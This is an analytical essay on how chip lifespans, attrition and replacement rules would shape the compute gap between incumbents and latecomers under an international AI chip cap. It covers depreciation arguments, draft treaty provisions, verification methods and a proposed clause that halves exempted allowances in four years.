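| Starting ratio | 10 to 7 | 2.3 to 1.9 |
| Improvement per chip in a count quota | 0% to 71% a year | 2.3 to 1.3 |
| Total quota, shared equally | 0.2 to 6.6 units a year | 6.7 to 1.5 |
| Division of 2 units a year | All to the incumbent, or all to the latecomer | 21 to 0.8 |

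Attrition barely changes the result within the range of rates that failure records support. The result depends most on who gets the new chips, and then on the size of the quota. Negotiators would decide both, but they would have to estimate attrition.

The strongest case that an exemption would expire by itself assumes a short, fixed chip lifespan and equal quotas. If every chip failed at four years old, the exempted stock would be gone by the fifth year, each side would have only its 4 units of recent chips, and the ratio would be 1. But the Jean Zay supercomputer already runs its GPUs intensively for longer than four years. If chips lasted six years, the ratio after five years would be 2.0, and if they lasted ten, it would be 2.5. A short lifespan also wouldn't help the latecomer under a freeze, since its own chips would fail on the same schedule.

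The starting ratio matters more than the table suggests, because a freeze would preserve whatever ratio existed on the day it began. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, which means they went from owning 1.7 times as much as everyone else combined to owning 2.4 times as much. If a freeze had begun at the end of 2025, and the five companies had then lost 5% of their chips a year while everyone else lost none, the ratio would have taken about seven years to return to its early 2024 level.

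## Whether short chip lives help or hurt latecomers

A latecomer can close the gap quickly if it gets most of the new chips. Without a treaty, though, new chips go to whoever can pay for them, and the incumbent usually has more money. Analysts disagree about whether short chip lives help or hurt latecomers in this market. They mostly write about companies buying chips while better ones keep arriving, so some of their conclusions change under a cap or when the competitors are countries.

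### How frequent replacement could help

The shorter a chip's life, the more an incumbent has to spend each year to maintain its computing power. If it has 10 units of computing power and every chip leaves service after three years, it has to buy 3.3 units a year, and a latecomer that buys the same amount will also have 10 units after three years. If chips lasted ten years, the incumbent would need to buy only 1 unit a year, and a latecomer that matched its purchases would take ten years to catch up.

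Newer chips also deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 49% a year, and at that rate a buyer could match a three-year-old fleet for about 30% of its original cost.

Owning no old chips gives a latecomer little advantage, because an incumbent can switch off an old chip once it earns less than its electricity costs. But an incumbent can be burdened by debt and by older halls that lack the power and cooling for new racks, and a latecomer starts without either.

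Short chip lives also matter less to investors who get their money back quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues argue that equally short payback periods usually offset short hardware lives, because a new data centre typically earns back its initial cost within a few quarters. This is plausible for the chips alone, since an H100 in constant use earns back most of its price in a year at the October 2026 rent. But a company with few customers may struggle to keep its chips busy.

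The latecomer also has to match the incumbent's spending. Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports capital spending of $45.2 billion between July and September 2026, and $58 billion in cash from operations. Very few newcomers could keep up with that for three years, so frequent replacement gives a new chance to compete mainly to states and other rich companies, such as SpaceX.

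### Low prices while customers choose

Kshirsagar made the opposite case in October 2025. He claims that AI chips are useful for one to three years, while companies spread their cost over five or six. Reported costs are therefore too low at first, which inflates reported profits and helps the companies raise money on good terms.

A cloud company can then give its partner cheap computing power, and the partner can offer low prices to businesses choosing an AI supplier. Kshirsagar's examples are Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google, which also develops its own models. By the fourth or fifth year, the cost of replacing chips appears in the accounts. But by then customers have signed long contracts, completed security reviews and built their software around one supplier, so they stay even if a newcomer offers something better. His precedent is Google's search engine, which kept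 its users even though they could switch with a click.

Kshirsagar illustrates the effect with Microsoft, which spends roughly $80 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and assumes that half of this pays for computing hardware. Spreading that $40 billion over three years comes to about $13.3 billion a year, compared with about $6.7 billion over six (he rounds these to $13 billion and $6.5 billion). The longer schedule lowers reported costs by about $6.7 billion a year at first.

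That covers only one year's purchases. If Microsoft bought $40 billion of hardware at the start of every year, the difference would grow and then disappear.

| Year | Yearly charge, three-year life | Yearly charge, six-year life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.3 billion | $6.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2 | $26.7 billion | $13.3 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 3 | $40 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
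| 4 | $40 billion | $26.7 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 5 | $40 billion | $33.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 6 | $40 billion | $40 billion | $0 |

This pattern fits Kshirsagar's estimate that reported costs stay artificially low for three to six years. However, the differences from the third year on appear only if the chips stay in service. If Microsoft had to scrap its first purchase after three years, it would record the remaining $20 billion as a loss, bringing that year's charge to $40 billion. Its accounts can overstate profits for longer only if the chips are still useful, and Kshirsagar assumes they are not.

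The sums have grown since he wrote. Between July and September 2026, Microsoft put about $34 billion, or about three-quarters of its capital spending, into short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. A year at that rate would produce a first-year difference of about $23 billion, which is large even for a company that earned more than $155 billion in operating income in the year to June (Microsoft, 2026).

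The claim that a long depreciation schedule lets Microsoft charge lower prices is weaker. The schedule doesn't change what Microsoft pays for its chips, so it provides no cash to cover low prices. It can help only indirectly, by making investors more willing to fund the company. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left that quarter after paying for its equipment, so it could afford to undercut a newcomer whatever schedule it used. Newer companies can also choose long schedules, and CoreWeave already uses a six-year one.

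### Old fibre and old chips

Kshirsagar also argues that a crash in AI spending, unlike the telecom crash of the early 2000s, would leave little for newcomers to buy. In the late 1990s, telecom equipment makers lent customers money to buy their products. Lucent's lending reached $8.1 billion, or 24% of its revenue. Between 2000 and 2003, 47 of the newer local phone companies went bankrupt, but other carriers could buy fibre-optic cable cheaply and use it for decades.

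He sees a similar risk in AI, where Nvidia has invested in companies that buy its chips. He puts Nvidia's investments and financing commitments at roughly $110 billion, or 67% of a year's revenue. If those customers failed, he expects that nobody could use three-year-old chips to compete with incumbents running the latest generation.

But a crash after fast growth would leave mostly young chips. If the crash had come in October 2025, newcomers could have bought fairly recent chips. They would still have had less time to benefit than the buyers of old fibre, because better chips would have kept coming out.

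Cao and colleagues found old V100 chips widely available for $60 after several waves of retirements, but chips become this cheap long after they stop being useful for training a leading model.

Around the end of November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply of Nvidia's advanced chips. If prices fell enough for new companies to buy current chips cheaply, the contrast with fibre would look much weaker.

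### Three scenarios and the evidence from 2026

In one of three market scenarios Kshirsagar describes, models keep improving as developers use more computing power, so the companies with the largest training fleets stay ahead. In another, models stop improving much, but customers find it too hard to switch suppliers.

In the third case, newcomers succeed in entering the market. Models again stop improving much, but suppliers adopt standard interfaces and customers can switch easily. Customers choose on price, and newcomers with newer, more efficient chips can undercut incumbents. Much of the incumbents' early spending turns out to have been wasted.

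Kshirsagar wrote that nobody yet knew which scenario was correct. In a draft paper from the same month, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2025) judged lasting lock-in the most likely.

Two of the scenarios assume a plateau that had not arrived a year later. According to Microsoft, Satya Nadella told investors in October 2026 that big advances in OpenAI's models had helped the company's cloud business. The first scenario, in which a large stock of chips matters most, therefore deserves more weight than Kshirsagar gave it when he judged that current science did not support it.

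Customers do seem more willing to switch models than he feared. Microsoft says the number of customers building AI agents with several models rose fivefold in a year, and that its revenue from open-source models rose tenfold. But these customers switch models inside Microsoft's cloud. Kshirsagar argues that businesses become tied to the whole cloud platform, and Microsoft's figures don't contradict that. New model developers may find it fairly easy to win business while the companies that own the chips keep their customers.

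Silicon Data's tracker showed H100 rents rising from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). This rise also weakens his premise, which he based on the same tracker's prices in December 2025, that old chips earned little more than their running costs. The H100 design was about four years old and earning more than before, which makes a five- or six-year life easier to defend. If that life is roughly right, incumbents' costs are not understated and there is no accounting subsidy.

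His conclusion that newcomers would find few cheap chips held up better, though the cause was scarcity. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, launched at about $8,565 in March 2025 and was listed at $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. CloudPe, an Indian cloud company, told the newspaper that it had bought much of its GPU fleet before prices rose and that its customers benefited. A competitor starting in August 2026 had to pay the higher price.

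### Advantages that outlast the chips

A trained model is a file, so it survives the chips that produced it. It loses value when competitors release better models. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) approximates the rate of loss, δ, as

δ = δ₀ + δ₁ × g + δ₂ × max(0, gap)

Here δ₀ covers server wear and code upkeep, g is how fast the best AI systems improve, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the size of the other two effects. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leading competitor's AI capital to the company's own. It is 0.69 for a company with half as much as the leader, and the formula sets it to zero for the leader, so laggards' models lose value faster. A cap that slowed progress would lower g and let existing models keep their value for longer, but laggards' models would still lose value faster than the leader's.

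The formula is theoretical, and in practice a lead in models may be short. Microsoft aims to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. But it has one of the world's largest fleets of chips, so a latecomer might take much longer.

Customer contracts are large but fairly short. Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of September 2026, with an average duration of 2.3 years. That total includes ordinary software, though, and Microsoft's Amy Hood has said many of the company's GPUs are under contract for most of their useful life. Incumbents also depend on customers renewing out of habit, and revenue from those renewals pays for the next generation of chips.

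Skilled staff can get more work from the same chips. Microsoft said in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant since the start of the year by improving chips, systems and software. Under a cap, a gain like that could be worth more than several years of new chips. But a latecomer with enough money can hire some of these staff.

Sites with power are harder to acquire. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 US data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Defends Data Center Buildout Amid Employee Concerns*. An incumbent with a connected building can replace its chips without facing that opposition again. Microsoft also has $329.1 billion of data centre leases that have not yet begun, with start dates through its 2033 fiscal year, according to BTW Media.

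Microsoft now expects its buildings to last much longer than its chips. On 29 July 2026, it announced that it had extended the accounting life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history and expected use. The change took effect on 1 July, the start of its 2027 fiscal year. The announcement appears in the transcript of the July earnings call, although ServerNews dates it to the October call.

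A building that lasts 25 years could house four generations of servers that each last six. But the 25-year figure is also an accounting estimate. The Uptime Institute, a data centre research group, put the average life of a data centre at 11.3 years in a 2024 study cited by ServerNews. New chips can make a building outdated by needing more power and cooling than it can supply. Under a freeze, a hall built for H100s would continue to suit the owner's chips for as long as they worked.

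### Paid-off chips under a cap

An owner that has already paid for an H100 spends about 20 cents an hour to run it. Under a freeze, a latecomer that needed more chips would have to rent them or buy used ones at the scarcity price. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, 100,000 H100s would cost a latecomer $2.4 billion a year, while an incumbent would spend about $175 million a year to run the same number of its own.

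*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes how incumbents could use such a gap even without a cap. They could profit by pricing tokens above their own running costs but below a newcomer's full cost, which would leave the newcomer losing money. The newcomer would have paid-off chips of its own only if it survived a full cycle of losses. The paper calls a shortage "doubly hostile to entrants" because entrants pay more for hardware while incumbents keep old chips in service, which holds down the price of basic AI services.

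Undercutting would cost the incumbent rental income, though, because it could rent out an H100 for $2.74 an hour instead of using it to sell cheap tokens. A profit-maximizing company might prefer to rent to the latecomer, who would get the computing power but pay a competitor for it. If rents stayed at that level for five years, each chip would earn its owner about $111,000 after running costs, more than four times its purchase price. The owner could spend that on repairs and staff, or use it to outbid the latecomer for any new chips the cap allowed. The incumbent's government could also forbid it to rent chips to a rival country.

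The argument that short chip lives help latecomers holds only if new chips are for sale. Under a freeze there are none, so a latecomer cannot catch up when old chips need replacing. If a quota of new chips went to the highest bidder, incumbents could outbid latecomers with the income from renting out their existing chips. Ageing would help a latecomer only if the treaty gave it chips that it could not have won in an open market.

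Kshirsagar's accounting argument would mostly stop applying under a strict freeze as well, since a long accounting life would be realistic. Lock-in might become stronger, because no newcomer could arrive with better chips. But losing business customers matters less between countries, because a government can require its own agencies and companies to use domestic AI if it has enough chips to serve them.

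### Evidence that would separate the two views

If frequent replacement helps latecomers, ownership should become less concentrated when a new generation of chips arrives. Nvidia's customers moved from Hopper to Blackwell chips during 2024 and 2025, yet the five largest owners' share of AI computing power rose over roughly the same period. That counts against the idea that replacement helps latecomers, though the owners' cash may explain the rise better than the age of their chips or their rivals' chips. Comparing newcomers with similar funding before and after a change of generation would be more informative.

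Testing the lock-in argument requires records of what customers do when their contracts end. If businesses that signed up in 2025 move to newer cloud companies in 2027 and 2028, low early prices kept them with the incumbents for only a few years. Records of chip retirements by model and age would show whether the incumbents' costs were ever understated.

A lasting fall in chip prices would test the comparison with fibre by showing whether newcomers buy the surplus and are still competing two or three years later, or whether incumbents buy most of it. Neither outcome would show what happens under a freeze. The closest evidence would come from places where buyers cannot legally get new chips, such as China. Researchers could measure how much of the local stock newcomers rent there, and how much of their revenue they pay to its owners.

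## Treaty terms that decide how long old chips count

Under a cap, the treaty would decide who can get new chips. The proposals published so far cover in detail how to find and track chips, but they cover much less about what should happen as the chips age.

### How existing proposals treat old and new chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed text, and it would let owners keep all their existing chips. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) into facilities open to inspectors. Each member would also have to submit a register of those chips, listing their types, locations and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days.

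New chips would remain legal. Inspectors would track each one from the factory to a registered facility. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to non-members. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, could limit yearly production but should allow enough for "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications".

The draft mentions ageing, but its articles on chips contain no lifespan, attrition rate or retirement age. They also leave open whether a member could replace old chips one for one or only up to the same computing power, and which members would get the expansion. Council decisions require consensus, so the United States or China could block any formula it disliked.

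Scher and colleagues would control chip sales less strictly than sales of chipmaking equipment because they expect chips to last only a few years. Another article of their draft treaty may undermine that assumption by restricting research on faster or more efficient AI chips and on better ways to make them. If that research stopped, replacements would be no better than the best existing designs, and old chips would become obsolete much more slowly.

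Scher and colleagues see a ban on making any AI chips as an alternative if inspectors could not track new chips reliably. They weigh the lower risk of smuggling against the loss of useful computing, but do not discuss what a ban would mean for members with small stocks. Krueger (2026) goes further in *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain*, proposing to get rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, which would leave no exempted stock.

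Al Ramiah and colleagues propose adjustable production quotas, which could be smaller while large exempted stocks last, but they give no formula for this. Their export rules would add a limit for each buyer, which a treaty could use to favour latecomers. The proposal would bring existing chips under control through new firmware or added security hardware. They do not mention chip lifetimes, attrition or retirement in any of these proposals.

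*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements, and only these two include production caps. Its scheme brings existing chips under control when their owners declare them or investigators find them, and new chips by tracking them from the factory. The scheme has no step for monitored chips that wear out, and the paper does not cover lifetimes, attrition or retirement.

All these proposals are mainly meant to prevent dangerous AI development, which may explain why they contain so little about chip ageing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, however many chips they had. A large stock would still let its owner serve more users and give them a head start if the treaty collapsed.

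### Six possible rules for old chips

A treaty that capped new chips would need a rule for old ones. The table applies six rules to an incumbent with 10 units of computing power and a latecomer with 1. Neither gets new chips unless the rule provides them. Chips fail at 5% a year in every row except the fifth. In that row, both stocks grew 2.5-fold a year before the treaty, and every chip runs until it is six years old.

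| Rule | Incumbent after five years | Latecomer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 7.8 | 0.8 | 10 |
| One new chip for each failed chip | 12.8 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Replacement by equal computing power | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 new unit a year, all for the latecomer | 7.8 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Retirement at six years old | 6.0 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Allowance shrinks about 16% a year | 4.2 | 0.4 | 10 |

Only the rule that gives new chips to the latecomer changes the ratio. The others change how much computing power both sides have.

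Without replacements, the incumbent's larger supply of salvaged parts would probably widen its lead a little.

Under one-for-one replacement, a stock would gradually get faster as its chips failed. The table assumes that owners replace H100s with B200s, which have 2.3 times the peak speed. Owners of A100s would gain more, because each replacement would be about seven times as fast as the chip that failed. If the latecomer had only A100s and the incumbent only H100s, the ratio would fall to 5.4 after five years, so this rule favours whoever starts with the older chips.

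Letting owners replace failed chips with new ones of equal computing power would keep each side's official computing power at its starting level. Scher and colleagues measure computing power by peak speed because they consider it more important than other features, such as memory. By that measure, a B200 would count as only 2.3 H100s, but it does the work of about 7 to 10 when running DeepSeek R1. An owner who replaced failed H100s with B200s could therefore get three to four times as much of that work from the same official computing power.

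Reserving new chips for parties with small stocks would help latecomers most. Negotiators would have to decide when the preference ends, because otherwise the latecomers would eventually gain the advantage over everyone else.

The incumbent could also end up using the reserved chips. With rents high, a small country might earn more by renting its new chips to the incumbent's companies than by using them itself. Incumbents could set up subsidiaries in countries that qualify. Inspectors would therefore have to know who uses the chips as well as where they are. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that cloud companies verify the identity of large customers, as banks do. The cloud companies would bear most of the cost. A customer could still avoid the check by splitting its work among several of them.

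Under a fixed retirement age, a young stock would last several years and then be retired quickly, and the party with older chips would lose them first. The treaty should count a chip's age from its manufacture, because owners could otherwise gain time by keeping chips in a warehouse.

A shrinking allowance would let negotiators choose the speed of the decline, whether or not chips failed. But if everyone's allowance shrank by the same percentage, the latecomer would still have a tenth of what the incumbent had.

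### What owners would do and how inspectors could check

The baseline date decides which chips count as old, so owners would try to buy as many as possible before it. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a one-year gap between the start of talks and the baseline date would make the exempted stock 2.5 times as large. Factories were already running near capacity in 2026, so much of the extra buying might take chips that would otherwise have gone to poorer buyers.

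Negotiators could prevent this rush by backdating the baseline to the day talks began. Inspectors would then compare each party's register with the chipmakers' shipping records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a stricter version in which companies document each transfer of chips and components, and inspectors audit factory inventories. These checks should be fairly cheap because few companies make leading chips, but they depend on access to factories in every producing country, including China.

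A full register would take longer. A version of the draft treaty on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an option to start with the largest sites. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 would have another 30 days. The biggest owners would have little time to move chips, but smaller owners would have longer to hide theirs.

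Hoarding spares makes most sense when owners can't get replacements. An owner might buy extra chips before the baseline and store them, where they would barely wear. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this by treating surplus and broken chips as working ones, so spares would use up part of any treaty allowance. Inspectors could check storerooms on their regular visits at little extra cost.

Spare parts are harder to count than whole chips. Scher and colleagues would require owners to get permission before salvaging parts from dead chips. Inspectors would then not have to trace loose memory and power components, but the rule would also prevent some repairs and so raise attrition, which might hurt a latecomer with few spare chips the most.

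Owners would also make their chips last longer by repairing them and running them at slower clock speeds. This would be legal under most of the six rules. Under a retirement age, though, an owner might cheat by giving an old chip the serial number of a younger one. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving every new chip a cryptographic identifier at the factory, but chips already in use would not have received one.

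Seals that show when someone has opened a server would make such swaps harder. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that a treaty needs tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof equipment, and he takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as his model. The agency has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. If the world had 20 million AI chips in servers of eight, sealing every server would take 2.5 million seals. Sealing whole rooms would be much cheaper, but inspectors would have to be there whenever a technician replaced a part.

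When a treaty lets owners replace failed chips, they gain from reporting working ones as failed. Scher and colleagues' draft would make this harder by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors had matched its serial number to the register, watched its destruction and issued a certificate. At 5% attrition, a stock of 20 million chips would lose about a million a year, or 2,700 a day. Owners could store the dead chips under seal and destroy them in large batches to keep the cost down.

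Inspectors who watch an old chip being destroyed can confirm that it is gone, but not that it was already broken. Under one-for-one replacement, an owner would therefore have good reason to destroy a working A100 to get a B200. Testing the chip first would be expensive and wouldn't help much, since an owner could damage it on purpose. It would be simpler to limit each party's yearly replacements to a fixed percentage of its stock, or to allow only replacements with equal computing power.

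Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every chip to check a register. If a share f of the entries is false, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of entries are false, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. The required sample hardly depends on the size of the stock, so the check would take little effort even for the largest owners.

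Sampling can't find chips that nobody declared. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps about a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a shipping container.

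The rule for old chips would affect how many owners hid them. A right to replace failed chips gives owners a reason to declare them, because undeclared chips can't be replaced under the treaty. A shrinking allowance makes hiding chips more attractive every year. Suppose a party hides 5% of its stock and none of those chips fail. Once its declared allowance has halved, it has 11% more computing power than the treaty permits, and once the allowance has halved again, it has 21% more.

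The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure (*Summary*, 2026). A treaty with a retirement or replacement rule would need records for each chip anyway. Inspectors could begin by counting chips and installing cameras to ensure that declared chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as possible immediately if governments let foreign inspectors in.

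Automatic monitoring inside the chips would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the technology to spread. A freeze could delay it further, because there would be no new chips to carry it. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could add such monitoring to existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips.

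### A clause that halves the allowance in four years

To halve an allowance in four years, a treaty has to cut it by 15.9% a year, since 0.841⁴ = 0.5. A simple clause could read:

> Each Party's exempted allowance equals the computing power of the AI chips it held on the baseline date. The allowance falls by 15.9% on every anniversary of that date. The Party shall then have 90 days to destroy any exempted chips above its allowance, with inspectors present. A failed chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction.

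The next table compares this allowance with natural attrition of 5% for a stock that starts at 100 units.

| Years since the baseline | Allowance under the clause | Left after 5% attrition alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 95 |
| 2 | 71 | 90 |
| 3 | 59 | 86 |
| 4 | 50 | 82 |
| 8 | 25 | 67 |

Natural attrition would take almost 14 years to halve the stock. Under the clause, an owner would lose 50 units in four years, of which about 15 would have failed and 35 would still work. The clause would have no effect if attrition exceeded about 17% a year, because chips would then fail faster than the allowance fell.

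The clause makes the exemption expire on a schedule, but its effect on the latecomer depends on who gets new chips. In the calculation below, the clause applies to both sides' exempted chips but not to new ones, and all chips fail at a rate of 5% a year.

| New chips | Ratio after four years without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| 1 unit a year for each side | 2.7 | 2.1 |
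| 1 unit a year for the latecomer only | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Under a freeze, the clause would help the latecomer only if it exempted small stocks. If the latecomer kept all its working chips while the incumbent's allowance halved, the ratio would fall to 6.1.

The unit used to measure the allowance would determine which chips owners gave up. If the allowance counts chips, an owner with equal numbers of A100s and H100s can scrap every A100, which halves the number of chips but removes only 24% of the computing power. The clause above avoids that by counting computing power.

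If the treaty counted computing power, owners might destroy their H100s first and keep their older A100s. At December 2025 rents, an A100 earned about two-thirds as much as an H100 but would use less than a third as much of the allowance, so it earned about twice as much per H100-equivalent. Rents would change under a treaty, but owners would probably still keep whichever chips earned the most per counted unit.

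### Objections to forced retirement

The most obvious objection to the clause is that it destroys useful machines. If the incumbent's 10 units represent 18 million H100-equivalents, it would have to destroy about 2 million working H100-equivalents in the first year alone. At the October 2026 rent, these would have earned about $44 billion a year after running costs. Scher and colleagues rejected destruction partly for this reason. They accept that it would lengthen the time anyone needed to break out of the treaty and build a superintelligent AI, but they think inspectors can track chips well enough to let the world keep using them.

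Owners could switch chips off instead of destroying them. Scher and colleagues would require this for chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. But chips barely wear while they are off, so a party that left the treaty could turn them back on in nearly the same condition. An exempted stock might therefore last longer in storage than in ordinary use.

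Another way to avoid the waste is to limit what each chip does. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose licences that let a chip perform a set number of operations before its owner has to ask for more. A treaty body could issue 15.9% fewer operations each year without anyone destroying a chip. They think a firmware version could be ready within a year but rate its resistance to tampering as low. A well-funded state might get round it, so it suits a treaty between parties that already have inspectors in each other's data centres.

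The more serious objection is that countries with many chips would refuse to join. The clause would burden the incumbent most, and its government might also have to compensate private owners. At $26,000 for each H100-equivalent, the working chips lost in the first year would cost about $52 billion, and scarcity under a freeze would probably raise the price. The naval powers agreed to scrap battleships in 1922, but they also fixed a ratio that protected the largest fleets. An incumbent would probably ask for similar protection, such as a guaranteed share of new chips, which could cancel the clause's benefit to latecomers.

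The clause might be easier to accept if it started later, for example in the third year, when owners would already have earned back most of what they paid for their newest chips. Negotiators could also let incumbents sell their surplus chips to latecomers instead of destroying them. The incumbent would still fall from 10 units to 5 in four years, but the latecomer would rise from 1 unit to about 4. Scher and colleagues' draft already has a procedure for such sales, with 14 days' notice and inspectors present. Owners would be paid, though their government might prefer destroying the chips to letting a rival use them.
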